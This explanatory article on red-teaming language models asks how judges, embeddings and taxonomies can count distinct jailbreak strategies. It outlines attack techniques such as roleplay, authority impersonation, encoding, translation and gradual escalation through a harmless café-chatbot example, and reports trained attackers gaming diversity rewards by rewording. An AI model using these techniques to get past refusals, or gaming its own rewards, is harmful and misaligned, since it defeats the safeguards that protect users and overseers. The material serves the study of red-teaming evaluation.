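# Language-model judges of whether two red-team attacks use distinct strategies

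## Red-team attacks, language-model judges and the limits of embedding distance

Red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and red teams look for ways to get an answer anyway, mostly by writing prompts. A *red-team attack* is a prompt or conversation written to make a model produce output it should refuse. People write some attacks by hand, but researchers also train language models to write them, and one training run can produce tens of thousands. Nobody reads that many, so researchers use a program, often another language model, to judge how many different ideas they contain.

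The *attacker* is the model or person that writes the attacks. The *victim* is the model under attack (also called the target, defender or blue team). Every attack has an *intent*, the harmful request itself, and a *strategy*, the technique for getting past refusal. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, covers six types of strategy: roleplay, encoding, authority impersonation, hypothetical framing, multi-turn attacks and direct requests.

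A harmless stand-in makes the distinction easier to see. Suppose a café runs a chatbot, and the owner has told it never to give out the recipe for the house lemonade. The intent is to get the recipe. Five attacks, in outline:

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| A | Asks for a short story in which a grandmother recites the recipe to a child |
| B | Asks for a film scene in which two waiters whisper the recipe over the sink |
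| C | Claims to come from a food-safety inspector who needs the recipe for a report |
| D | Asks for a short story in which an inspector orders a cook to read the recipe aloud |
| E | Chats about the history of lemonade, then moves over five turns to sweeteners and finally to quantities |

A and B use the same strategy, fictional framing, though they may have few words in common. C relies on a claim of authority. D puts a claim of authority inside a story, and E escalates gradually.

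The usual measure of an attacker is its *attack success rate*, the percentage of intents for which it gets the victim to produce the forbidden output. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and tested it against Claude Opus 4.6 on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. It succeeded on 27.9% of the intents with one attempt at each, and on 71.0% with ten.

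### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker that writes only grandmother stories could reach a 100% success rate on the lemonade chatbot, but the owner wouldn't learn whether posing as an inspector also works. If the owner then trained the chatbot on those attacks, it might learn to refuse the stories but still give the recipe to anyone posing as an inspector. So the number of distinct strategies matters as well as the success rate, but training an attacker to succeed tends to reduce that number.

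The mechanism is visible in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that several recent attackers use. For each intent the attacker writes a group of attacks, and each attack *i* receives a reward $r_i$. The training signal for that attack is its *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. Take eight attacks on the lemonade chatbot, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let two of them succeed, both stories. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each story gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the six failures about −0.58. The inspector loses ground even if a slightly better inspector would have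 worked. Nothing in the formula pays an attack for being different from its neighbours.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used their system, AdvGRPO, to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps to attack GPT-4.1. They then generated eight attacks for each AdvBench test intent and read a sample of them. The attacker succeeded 83.9% of the time, but it almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel and changed only the phrasing.

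That judgement was made by eye, without a count of strategies. Besides success, the reward scored the attack's own text, including how well it followed a strategy described in the attacker's instructions. This second component could explain some of the narrowness, and Bullwinkel and colleagues name training with several sets of instructions as a remedy they did not try. They also trained victim models alongside their attackers. The most robust victim succumbed to only 4.7% of the attacks in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, but to 24.0% of a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attackers' crime novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the gap. Hand-made attacks have a similar problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, finds that methods built on human-guided strategies often recycle fixed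 patterns.

### Measuring variety with embeddings

The cheapest way to put a number on variety uses an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, returns 3,072 numbers for any text. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ line up:

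$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Embedding distance* is one minus this similarity. For a set of $n$ attacks with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr).$$

Suppose the similarities among the first three lemonade attacks are 0.80 for A and B, 0.70 for A and C, and 0.60 for B and C (invented figures). The distances are then 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and $D$ is 0.30. If a third story, set on a spaceship and full of technical vocabulary, replaced the inspector, the three similarities could easily stay the same. $D$ would still be 0.30, even though the set would now contain one strategy instead of two.

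For all that, the measure does register severe repetition. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, compared an attacker trained for unsafe responses alone with attackers that also earned rewards for novelty. All of them succeeded on 87 to 89% of attacks. The mean distance was 0.031 for the plain attacker and 0.36 to 0.38 for the others, and the sample attacks from the plain one are close variants of a single crude question. (These attackers chose their own topics, so the figures mix variety of intent with variety of strategy.)

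Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used the measure to check the AdvGRPO finding under cleaner conditions. Tava rewarded the attacker only for success, put no strategies in its instructions, and measured distances only between attacks with the same intent. All three runs, each producing 36,864 training attacks, ended with less variety, at 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's mean distance. Success on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Two of the runs became more varied before they narrowed, one of them reaching 1.66 times its starting distance. Tava decided when to stop after looking at intermediate results, which makes the confidence intervals less trustworthy than they look.

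*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a follow-up by the same author (Tava, 2026), identifies the reward as the likely source of the narrowing. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that most resembled an earlier failure, so rewarding success can push the attacker toward attacks like its earlier successes. The narrowing came sooner when the victim was frozen. After twelve updates, the attacker with a frozen victim had kept about 50% of its embedding distance, against 89% for the attacker whose victim went on learning, though each condition had a single run. Tava also lists the measure itself as a possible cause, because embedding distance can fall when attacks change in length even if the variety of strategies stays the same. Length accounted for part of the decline in these runs.

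### What embedding distance tracks

Song and colleagues tested directly whether embeddings respond to an attack's strategy, and found that they mostly reflect its intent, meaning what it asks for. They took 50 intents from AdvBench and strategies from two published taxonomies, five from Déjà Vu and nine from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a prompt for each combination of intent and strategy, and two embedding models turned the prompts into vectors. With the Déjà Vu strategies and the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, prompts that shared both intent and strategy had a mean similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the intent lowered it to 0.347. Across both taxonomies and both embedding models, changing the strategy lowered mean similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, and changing the intent lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

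Holding the intent fixed, as Tava does, removes the largest distortion, but the remaining signal is weak. On the Déjà Vu figures just given, a set of attacks on one intent would have a mean distance of about 0.28 if they all used the same strategy and about 0.35 if no two shared a strategy. Every level of strategy diversity falls within that narrow range, and ordinary differences in wording also shift the mean. The size of the effect should be treated with some caution. The published figures are averages with no measure of spread, so they don't show how often two attacks with the same strategy are farther apart than two with different strategies. One model wrote all the prompts, and the experiment did not check that each prompt carried out its assigned strategy. If many did not, the true effect of strategy is larger.

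A similarity cut-off does not solve the problem, because it is specific to an embedding model. *JPRO* (2025), a study of attacks that combine text and images, counts an attack as unique when its embedding similarity stays below 0.6. The average Déjà Vu pair with one intent and two different strategies has a similarity of 0.649 under Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0.595 under text-embedding-3-large, so the same threshold would merge the pair under the first model and narrowly separate it under the second.

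Song and colleagues partly correct for this by fitting a linear transformation that removes from the vectors whatever a linear predictor could use to recognize the intent, then measuring distance on what is left. On AdvBench, the correction reverses the ranking of two attackers when attacks with the same intent are compared. X-Teaming scores as more varied than TROJail before the correction (0.267 against 0.243, on a scale that halves the usual distance) and as much less varied after it (0.212 against 0.350). The corrected vectors still reflect persona, output format and phrasing as well as strategy, so the distance between them does not give the number of strategies. To count strategies, Song and colleagues use a language model to label them.

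AdvGRPO reports a case where embedding distance increased but the strategy seemed to stay the same. To counter the repetition, Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded randomness in the first five tokens of each attack, which usually set the framing. Mean embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34 and word overlap between attacks fell, while the success rate dropped from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they read the attacks, they found documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants alongside the crime novels. They concluded that the variety was superficial because every version placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Another reader might object that a security consultant has more in common with the food-safety inspector than with the grandmother. Embedding distance cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what counts as the same strategy.

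Rewarding embedding distance during training worsens the problem, because the attacker can learn to increase the distance in whatever way is easiest. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads), reports that the attackers it studied could satisfy their diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies.

### Language models as judges

A *language-model judge* is a language model that receives a text, a question about it and usually a rubric, and returns a verdict. Red teaming already uses such judges to decide whether an attack worked. In *AutoRISE* (2026), three models from different companies each read the attack and the victim's response, then return a yes-or-no verdict on harmful compliance, a severity score from 0 to 5, a confidence estimate and a short rationale. The attack counts as a success when at least two of the three verdicts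 are yes.

The choice of judge matters even for this fairly concrete question. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares the verdicts of three judge models with the labels of two doctoral students on 279 conversations. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real violations it catches, were 86%, 66% and 62%. *TRAP* (2026) concludes that published success rates are directly comparable only when they come from the same evaluation procedure. Both results concern judges of success, which rely mainly on the victim's response. A *strategy judge* looks at the attack instead and has to identify how it works, whether or not it succeeded.

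One of the two ways to pose the question is *pairwise judgment*, in which the strategy judge reads two attacks and labels their strategies as the same or different. The labels from many pairs can be used to calculate the share of pairs that differ or to sort the attacks into groups.

In *strategy labelling*, the judge reads one attack at a time and names its strategy or strategies, either from a fixed list or in its own words. The number of distinct labels is the number of strategies. If the judge labels A and B as fictional framing and C as a claim of authority, the three attacks count as two strategies. Attack D could receive both labels, and a judge comparing it with A would have to decide whether one shared label is enough to call their strategies the same.

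## What it means for two attacks to use the same strategy

A new intent or new wording does not make a new strategy. For example, asking the lemonade chatbot for a story in which the grandmother recites the code to the café's back door, instead of the recipe, would be the same strategy with a different intent.

A *template*, as Song and colleagues use the word, is a fixed frame that an attacker reuses for different requests, such as a researcher who introduces herself the same way and demands the same output format every time. A template contains a strategy, but it also fixes the characters, the setting and the form of the answer, so two templates can contain the same strategy. Song and colleagues reward varied strategies and varied content separately, because an attacker rewarded only for varied strategies could cover every strategy on their list and still write only one template for each.

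A *persona*, the character someone plays in an attack, can be incidental or can be the strategy itself. Replacing the grandmother with a grandfather leaves the story working the same way, but changing the customer who asks for the recipe into a food-safety inspector gives the chatbot a new reason to answer. Some cases are hard to classify. To show variety, Song and colleagues print the openings of five attacks on one intent and describe them as fiction, an essay about an attacker's methods, a bank employee's pretext and a con artist's story. The fiction and the con artist's story might equally be one strategy with two characters.

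### Three criteria of sameness

Defining a strategy as a technique for getting past refusal does not determine when two techniques are the same. Under one criterion, *shared description*, two attacks use the same strategy if a single written description of a technique fits both. For example, "puts the request inside a story" fits A and B but not C. Anyone with the text of the attacks can apply this criterion, but the result depends on how broad the description is. A broader description, "gives the chatbot a harmless-looking purpose for answering", fits all of A to D.

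By another criterion, two attacks use the same strategy if the victim's refusal fails for the same reason. *SoK* suggests this criterion when it warns that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit fundamentally different vulnerabilities and so need different defences. Its taxonomy sorts attacks by their dominant mechanism, but "mechanism" often means how the attacker produced the prompt. One of the seven categories holds attacks that a language model writes and refines, and another holds attacks built on manipulative devices that people designed. The grandmother story could belong to either, depending on whether a model or a person wrote it, even though the chatbot's refusal would fail for the same reason in both cases.

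The café's owner might care most about a third criterion, the *same fix*, under which two attacks use the same strategy if one repair would stop both. But repairs can be as broad or as narrow as anyone likes. A chatbot that refuses every message about lemonade stops all five attacks, and a filter that blocks the exact text of A stops only A. Developers do make narrow repairs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of seven commercial models against common attacks. They adapted published prompts instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the widely circulated texts. In their view, the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt. A sensible version of the criterion would therefore require a repair that stops the attack even when it is reworded and still lets customers ask ordinary questions about lemonade.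 More than one repair can meet that condition, and only an experiment can show what a given repair stops.

Two attacks can be the same strategy under one criterion and different strategies under another. Suppose one customer asks for the recipe in Welsh, and another asks in English with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet. These are two strategies under a list with separate entries for translation and encoding. But if the chatbot learned to refuse only requests in plain English, its refusal fails for the same reason both times, so they are one strategy when classified by the cause of failure. Classifying them by whether one fix stops both could give either result, depending on the fix. Teaching the chatbot to refuse in Welsh stops only the first customer, while converting every message to plain English before checking it stops both.

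Two attacks can also fit the same description but work for different reasons and need different fixes. Suppose the chatbots at two cafés receive the same message in a letter-shift cipher. One gives in because its training included no ciphers. The other would answer the request even in plain text, but a keyword filter normally blocks it, and the filter doesn't detect the keywords in cipher. Timm and colleagues allow for both explanations, saying that a disguised request may work because the model had less safety training on that form of text or because the disguise gets the request past an external safeguard.

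Why a refusal fails depends on both the attack and the victim. A strategy judge that reads only the attacks can check directly whether the same description fits both, but to apply the other two criteria, it has to guess how some victim would behave.

### Attacks built from several techniques

Attack D, the story about an inspector, combines two techniques. Such combinations are common enough that Timm and colleagues built their tests around them. They call a single technique a *primitive* and a combination of two or more a *composite*. A composite specifies which primitives are present and how they fit together. A *variant* fills in all the remaining content, including details such as the file format or character, and is what they send to a model and score. Replacing the grandmother with a grandfather therefore gives a new variant of the same attack, while adding an inspector gives a new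 composite.

Each primitive has one of four roles. A *core strategy* carries the request and could work as an attack by itself. An *augmentation*, such as a persona or an appeal to a false authority, supports a core strategy but does not carry the request. A *transformation* changes the form of the content by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image. A *follow-up* is a fixed message that the attacker sends after the victim's first reply. The list of 67 primitives has 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups.

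A variant has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. Simple multiplication gives

$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6.1 \times 10^{9}$$

combinations, where 18 and 7 include the option of using none. Many of these don't fit together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations in the hundreds of millions. Someone who asked how many strategies their collection contains could defensibly hear 23, 67 or several hundred million.

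The same ambiguity affects their results. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 variants, and 385 of them were "universal" jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, meaning that each succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas. All 385 come from the same 23 core strategies. Timm and colleagues also compared the red-teamer's variants with randomly assembled ones. In the two models that proved vulnerable, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and subject areas. They conclude that the expert's attacks exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones. The correlation shows that both sets found the same subject areas weak, but not why the refusals failed, so the number of separate weaknesses behind the 385 successes remains unknown.

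### Hard pairs

If one attack has a grandmother recite the recipe to a child and another has a pirate captain shout it to his crew, it is easy to judge that they use the same strategy despite the change of persona. One description fits both stories, and it is hard to think of a reasonable fix that would block the first attack but not the second. The judgment becomes difficult only when the new character brings a reason of its own, as the inspector does in D.

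Role play and hypotheticals are harder to sort. One customer tells the chatbot to play a retired barista who keeps no secrets. Another asks what the lemonade would contain in a world where cafés had no secret recipes. The Gemma study lists roleplay and hypothetical framing as separate types. A worked example by Song and colleagues also gives them different labels, one for a turn that sets up a story and another for a later turn that reasons from a supposed event. Yet both customers imagine a situation where the owner's rule seems not to apply. If that is why the chatbot answers, both attacks work for the same reason. Forbidding the chatbot to play other characters would stop only the first attack, whereas training it to keep the secret in any imagined setting should stop both. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the broader view when they dismissed their attacker's screenplays and security consultants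 as superficial variety.

Translating the grandmother story into Welsh keeps the story and adds a transformation. If the chatbot already gives the recipe in English, the translation doesn't help the attack, but if it refuses in English and answers in Welsh, the change of language is at least part of why the attack worked. It may not be clear from the text alone whether the attacker chose Welsh as a technique or simply speaks it.

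The comparison of A with D raises a similar question, because D keeps A's fictional frame and adds a claim of authority. Song and colleagues deliberately allow several strategies in one turn, so that an attacker can add a neglected strategy without giving up the one that works. This protects the success rate, but it also means that an attacker can earn a reward for an addition that contributes nothing. Timm and colleagues estimate such contributions with a primitive's *marginal lift*, the success rate of the variants that include it minus the success rate of those that do not. For several primitives that the red-teamer left out, the lift was close to zero or negative. Adding one of these gives an attack a new description, though probably no new way past refusal. ("Probably", because the lift is an average over many combinations and some primitives helped against one model and not another.)

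Attacks over several turns add the problem of order. Swapping two of the early topics in attack E would leave the gradual escalation intact, but opening with the quantities would destroy it. Song and colleagues' training reward ignores order. For conversation $i$, their judge counts the turns $n_{i,k}$ that use strategy $k$, and the program converts the counts into shares:

$$p_{i,k} = \frac{n_{i,k}}{\sum_{k'} n_{i,k'}}.$$

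In the five-turn worked example, one turn has no label and another has two. Gradual escalation appears twice and three other strategies once each, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Reordering the turns doesn't change these shares as long as each turn keeps its labels. A conversation that establishes the inspector and then asks for a story therefore counts as the same as one that starts with the story and introduces the inspector later. If the inspector is convincing only after some friendly conversation, the shares omit part of the technique.

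### Granularity

Song and colleagues use two lists of very different *granularity*. The one that guides training has seven strategies:

- Gradual Escalation
- Role & Scene Manipulation
- Logical Exploits
- Injection & Mandates
- Obfuscation & Encoding
- Output Format & Manipulation
- Framing, Authority & Emotional Pressure

On this list, A and B fall under Role & Scene Manipulation, C under Framing, Authority & Emotional Pressure, D under both, and E under Gradual Escalation, so the five attacks use three strategies. A sixth customer who pleads that a glass of this lemonade is her dying father's last wish would not raise the count, because emotional pressure and authority share an entry. If they had separate entries, the six attacks would use four strategies.

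For evaluation, Song and colleagues switch to the Déjà Vu taxonomy because it is independent of the training list. Its 397 entries, which its creators call "skills", have names such as "fictional context masking" and "stepwise instruction elicitation". Because the lists are independent, an entry may not fit within just one of the seven strategies. For example, "stepwise instruction elicitation" could overlap with both Gradual Escalation and Output Format & Manipulation.

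Some of the 397 entries also depend on what the attacker wants. One covers requests for where to get illicit goods, as distinct from how to make them. In the café, that would separate a grandmother story asking where the owner buys his lemons from one asking for the recipe. Another entry covers direct requests for help with wrongdoing, which use no technique for getting past refusal. A finer list can therefore raise a count by splitting intents as well as strategies, and a reader can't tell which has happened from the number of entries alone.

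### Why a count needs an equivalence relation

The hard pairs arguably cause a deeper problem for counting than the ordinary borderline cases that any classification has.

Its first premise is that counting strategies means sorting attacks into groups, with every attack in exactly one group. This works only if "uses the same strategy as" is an *equivalence relation*, which means it must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. *Reflexive* means that every attack uses the same strategy as itself. *Symmetric* means that if A uses the same strategy as D, then D uses the same strategy as A. *Transitive* means that if A uses the same strategy as D, and D uses the same strategy as C, then A uses the same strategy as C. If all three properties hold, the attacks fall into separate groups, and the number of groups is the number of strategies. Counting labels instead of attacks has the same requirement,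 since every use of a technique then has to fall under a definite label.

The next premise is that judged similarity need not be transitive. A and D are both stories. D and C both rely on an inspector. A and C have neither in common. A judge that looks for a substantial resemblance could reasonably answer "same" for A and D, "same" for D and C, and "different" for A and C. (How often language models really return such triples is a matter for measurement.)

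A numerical cut-off leaves the same gap. Suppose two attacks count as the same when their distance $d$ is at most $t$. For an ordinary distance,

$$d(A,C) \le d(A,D) + d(D,C) \le 2t,$$

so A and C can be up to twice as far apart as the cut-off allows. Using shares like those of Song and colleagues, A is all fiction, C is all authority and D is half of each. If the distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares, it comes to 0.5 for A and D, 0.5 for D and C, and 1 for A and C. A cut-off of 0.5 joins the first two pairs and separates the third.

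It follows that the judgments alone do not determine a count. Someone has to add a rule for turning them into groups, and these three attacks can yield any number from one to three:

| Rule | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of shared techniques is enough | A, D and C together | 1 |
| Every two attacks in a group must share a technique | A with D, and C alone (or D with C, and A alone) | 2 |
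| All attacks in a group must have exactly the same techniques | A, D and C separately | 3 |

The choice matters more with a large collection. The chain rule would be almost useless on Timm and colleagues' variants, because switching augmentations on and off one at a time could lead to a variant with entirely different augmentations, even though each step would look trivial.

"Same strategy" is a transitive relation once someone has specified what must be identical. For example, "has exactly the same techniques as" is an equivalence relation, provided that it is clear which techniques each attack has. A judge that is asked only "same strategy or different?" must choose what to compare. It can compare the use of fiction in one pair and appeals to authority in the next, so its verdicts may not be transitive.

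### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that a statement of similarity is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect the things are similar, just as "to the left of" is incomplete until someone says what the thing is to the left of. Counting shared properties does not help. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so $n$ things have $2^n - 1$ properties among them, and any two things share exactly $2^{n-2}$. The five lemonade attacks therefore have 31 properties, and every pair shares 8. By this count, the two stories A and B have no more in common than A and the inspector. They seem more alike only because some properties matter more than others, and according to Goodman, which ones matter varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport, a pilot cares about the weight of the luggage, while a passenger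 cares about who owns it and where it is going.

Goodman also shows that every pair in a group can share a feature even if no feature is common to the whole group. For example, one disc could be red and blue, another blue and yellow, and a third yellow and red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The equivalent lemonade attacks would be a story about an inspector, an inspector who escalates gradually, and a story that escalates gradually. A judge could answer "same" for all three pairs without violating transitivity, but the resulting group would have no single strategy common to all three attacks.

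Psychologists have defended similarity against part of this criticism. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that a claim of similarity must specify in what respects things are similar, but argue that the act of comparing supplies these respects systematically. In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as one that could be seen as having three prongs or four. Each student saw it next to a drawing that clearly had three prongs or one that clearly had four, and tended to describe it to match. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing fitted its neighbour and 4.86 fitted the other reading. With unambiguous drawings, the students mostly mentioned features that set the two apart.

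The experiment tested people and drawings rather than language models and attacks, but it suggests how pairwise judgment could produce the chain from A to C. A judge may see D as a story when comparing it with A and as a claim of authority when comparing it with C, and each verdict would be reasonable on its own.

How similar two items seem can also depend on which other items are shown with them. Medin and colleagues describe an earlier study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Including Poland drew attention to political systems (the study dates from the Cold War), while including Norway drew attention to geography. If strategy judges behave similarly, a judge that sorts a whole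 batch of attacks could group attack D with A in one batch and with C in another. Such shifts may follow rules, as Medin and colleagues maintain, but a strategy count that depends on which other attacks are in the batch is hard to compare with other researchers' counts.

### Can a codebook draw the line?

A natural reply is to write the relevant respects down in a *codebook*, a taxonomy with instructions for applying it. Goodman's own discussion supports this idea, since he holds that two performances are of the same symphony if both comply with the score, however different they sound. If a codebook settles which labels each attack has, then "has exactly the same labels as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so the number of distinct strategies is well defined.

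This answers the logical objection only if the codebook has a rule for attacks with several labels. Treating attacks as the same when they share at least one label brings back the chain from A through D to C. Requiring identical sets of labels avoids the chain, but seven strategies can produce up to 127 non-empty sets. Keeping only the dominant label, as *SoK* does for methods that span several of its categories, also puts each attack in one group, but someone must then decide whether D is mainly a story or mainly a claim of authority.

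The harder question is where the codebook comes from, since attacks have no equivalent of a symphony's score. Goodman says that what counts as repeating an experiment depends on the theory under test, and what counts as repeating an everyday action depends on our purposes. Someone told to "do that again" after swatting a fly, for example, may wonder whether to find another fly or repeat the movement. A codebook for attacks could similarly be based on a theory of why refusals fail, or on the purpose of deciding what to repair. Song and colleagues' lists of seven and 397 entries both allow a definite count, and neither count makes the other wrong. A count such as "twelve strategies" is therefore meaningful only together with the list and the rule for combinations.

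Readers can also interpret the same definitions differently. One reader might label "Imagine my grandmother telling me the recipe" a story and another a hypothetical. Each reader's labels would still produce consistent groups, because sharing a label is transitive. But the two readers would have different groups, and perhaps different numbers of groups, from the same codebook.

Finally, a fixed list has no entry for a technique that nobody has described yet, a limitation Song and colleagues acknowledge in their taxonomy. A codebook can include an "other" category, but that would merge every new strategy into one. An open comparison has an advantage with new techniques because, as Medin and colleagues observe, people can call two things similar while leaving open which further properties they share. A judge without a list might notice that two unfamiliar attacks work alike before anyone has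 named the technique, though its answer would again depend on the respect in which it happened to compare them.

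## Asking a judge whether two attacks are the same or different

Pairwise judgment replaces a cheaper rule, the embedding threshold. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes WildTeaming, a system that builds attacks from techniques found in real chat logs. It counts two attacks as different when their cosine similarity is below 0.75, which makes it possible to check whether an attacker can succeed in more than one way. Each attacker gets 30 attempts per request, and its score is

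$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}^{@i},$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}$ is the percentage of requests for which it finds $i$ successful attacks that all count as different. An attacker that always found one success and never a second would score 20%. AutoDAN, a method that evolves hand-written prompts, scored between 19.4% and 20.0% against four open models. Against one of them, Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming scored 88.1%, while PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attacks, scored 59.5%. Their ordinary success rates were almost level, at 93.1% and 94.3%.

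The gap between 88.1% and 59.5% depends partly on the choice of 0.75 as the similarity threshold. Among the first five successful attacks on Vicuna, the mean similarity was 0.722 for WildTeaming and 0.790 for PAIR, so the threshold falls between the two means. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 could change the gap substantially.

The WildTeaming cut-off of 0.75 also does not mark the boundary between strategies. Song and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B and found a mean similarity of 0.717 between attacks that shared both intent and strategy. With that model, the WildTeaming rule would count an average pair of these attacks as different. *JPRO* reports that its attacker needed 11.73 attempts to find five unique attacks, but it used a cut-off of 0.6 and a different embedding model, so this result cannot be compared with WildTeaming's.

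### What the judge reads

Suppose the owner of the café has collected 200 attacks on the lemonade chatbot. To compare them directly, a program puts two at a time into a fixed prompt for the strategy judge. The instruction might be: "Both messages try to get the same recipe. Do they use the same technique for getting past the chatbot's refusal? Ignore names, setting and wording." The judge writes a sentence or two of reasoning and then "same" or "different".

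The opening words of that instruction are true only if every attack has the same intent. Song and colleagues calculate their embedding measure both within one intent and across a whole benchmark. Across the benchmark, about nine pairs in ten have different intents, which raises the distance for every attacker. A language model may be better than an embedding at ignoring the topic, but comparing only attacks with the same intent removes the problem. With 20 attacks on each of ten intents, it also cuts the number of pairs to judge from 19,900 to 1,900. The drawback is that the results don't measure repetition across intents, so an attacker that uses the same five strategies for every intent looks the same as one that invents five new strategies for each.

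The alternative is to mask the intent, replacing the recipe in every attack with a neutral placeholder so that the judge can compare attacks on different requests. That is easy with attack A, where a grandmother recites the recipe to a child. Attack E begins with several turns on the history of lemonade, so the topic runs through the whole conversation and a placeholder in the last turn would hide little. Masking also requires finding the request in each attack, and if a second model does this, its mistakes end up in the text the judge reads.

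A designer must also decide whether to show the judge the victim's replies. The replies would give the judge some evidence of why the refusal failed, but they might also lead it to label two grandmother stories as different merely because one of them worked.

### Wording the question

The definition of sameness probably affects the count of distinct strategies more than anything else in the prompt. Two papers define it for solutions to maths problems, where "strategy" means roughly what it does for attacks. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge to separate solutions only when the overall strategies are "completely distinct" and to disregard differences in sub-steps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tells its judge to answer "different" for clearly different methods, and also for solutions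 that share a general approach but differ in intermediate steps crucial to the result.

Hu and colleagues give the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ as an example. Two students who both use the quadratic formula share a strategy, however much of the algebra each writes out, while a student who factors the equation uses a different one. If one student first derives the formula by completing the square, the strategy is still the same under Hu and colleagues' instruction, but a judge following Li and colleagues' instruction could fairly call it different. Attacks can differ in the same way. One customer moves gradually from the history of lemonade to sweeteners and then to quantities, while another gets there by way of the price of lemons. Both escalate gradually but take different steps, so two judges could each follow one of the instructions faithfully and still reach conflicting verdicts.

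The direction of the question may also matter. In Li and colleagues' maths prompt, "yes" means that two strategies differ, but in their prompt for ordinary text, it means that two responses are equivalent. A judge that tended to answer yes would label too many strategies as different with the maths prompt and too many responses as equivalent with the other.

Both prompts force a choice between two answers, which suits A and B better than A and D. A scale from 1 to 5, or a third answer such as "partly", would show that A and D share only one technique. But someone must still decide which scores count as "same" before counting anything. This brings back a threshold, although the points on this scale are described in words.

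A judge may change its verdict when the two attacks swap places, so careful evaluators query it once in each order and set a rule for disagreements. Suppose a judge answers "same" 10% of the time when the strategies differ (a false merge) and "different" 10% of the time when they match (a false split). If the program records "same" only when both answers are "same", and the errors are independent, false merges fall to 1% and false splits rise to 19%. Accepting a single "same" has the opposite effect. The real changes would be smaller, because whatever misleads a judge in one order is likely to mislead it in the other.

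All this has to happen for every pair of attacks. With $n$ attacks there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 200 attacks make 19,900 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 39,800 calls. One of Tava's training runs produced 36,864 attacks, which would make about 680 million pairs without a rule to compare only attacks with the same intent.

### From verdicts to a count

The simplest summary of the verdicts is the share of pairs that the judge calls different. Li and colleagues score each output in a similar way, by the share of the other outputs that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are unlike any of the rest, the matching jokes score 2/3 each and the others score 1. Calculating the share doesn't require sorting outputs into groups, so it doesn't matter whether the verdicts are transitive. The share is less useful for estimating the number of strategies.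 In a large collection with $k$ equally common strategies, it is about $1 - 1/k$, or 0.50 for two strategies, 0.90 for ten and only 0.95 for twenty. If the strategies are not equally common, collections with different numbers of strategies can have the same share.

Counting strategies requires sorting the attacks into groups. Each attack can be drawn as a dot, with a line between two dots whenever the judge answered "same". One rule, the chain rule, is to count each *connected component* as one strategy. A connected component is a set of all the dots that lines join, directly or through other dots. The chain rule puts A, D and C in one group even though the judge called A and C different.

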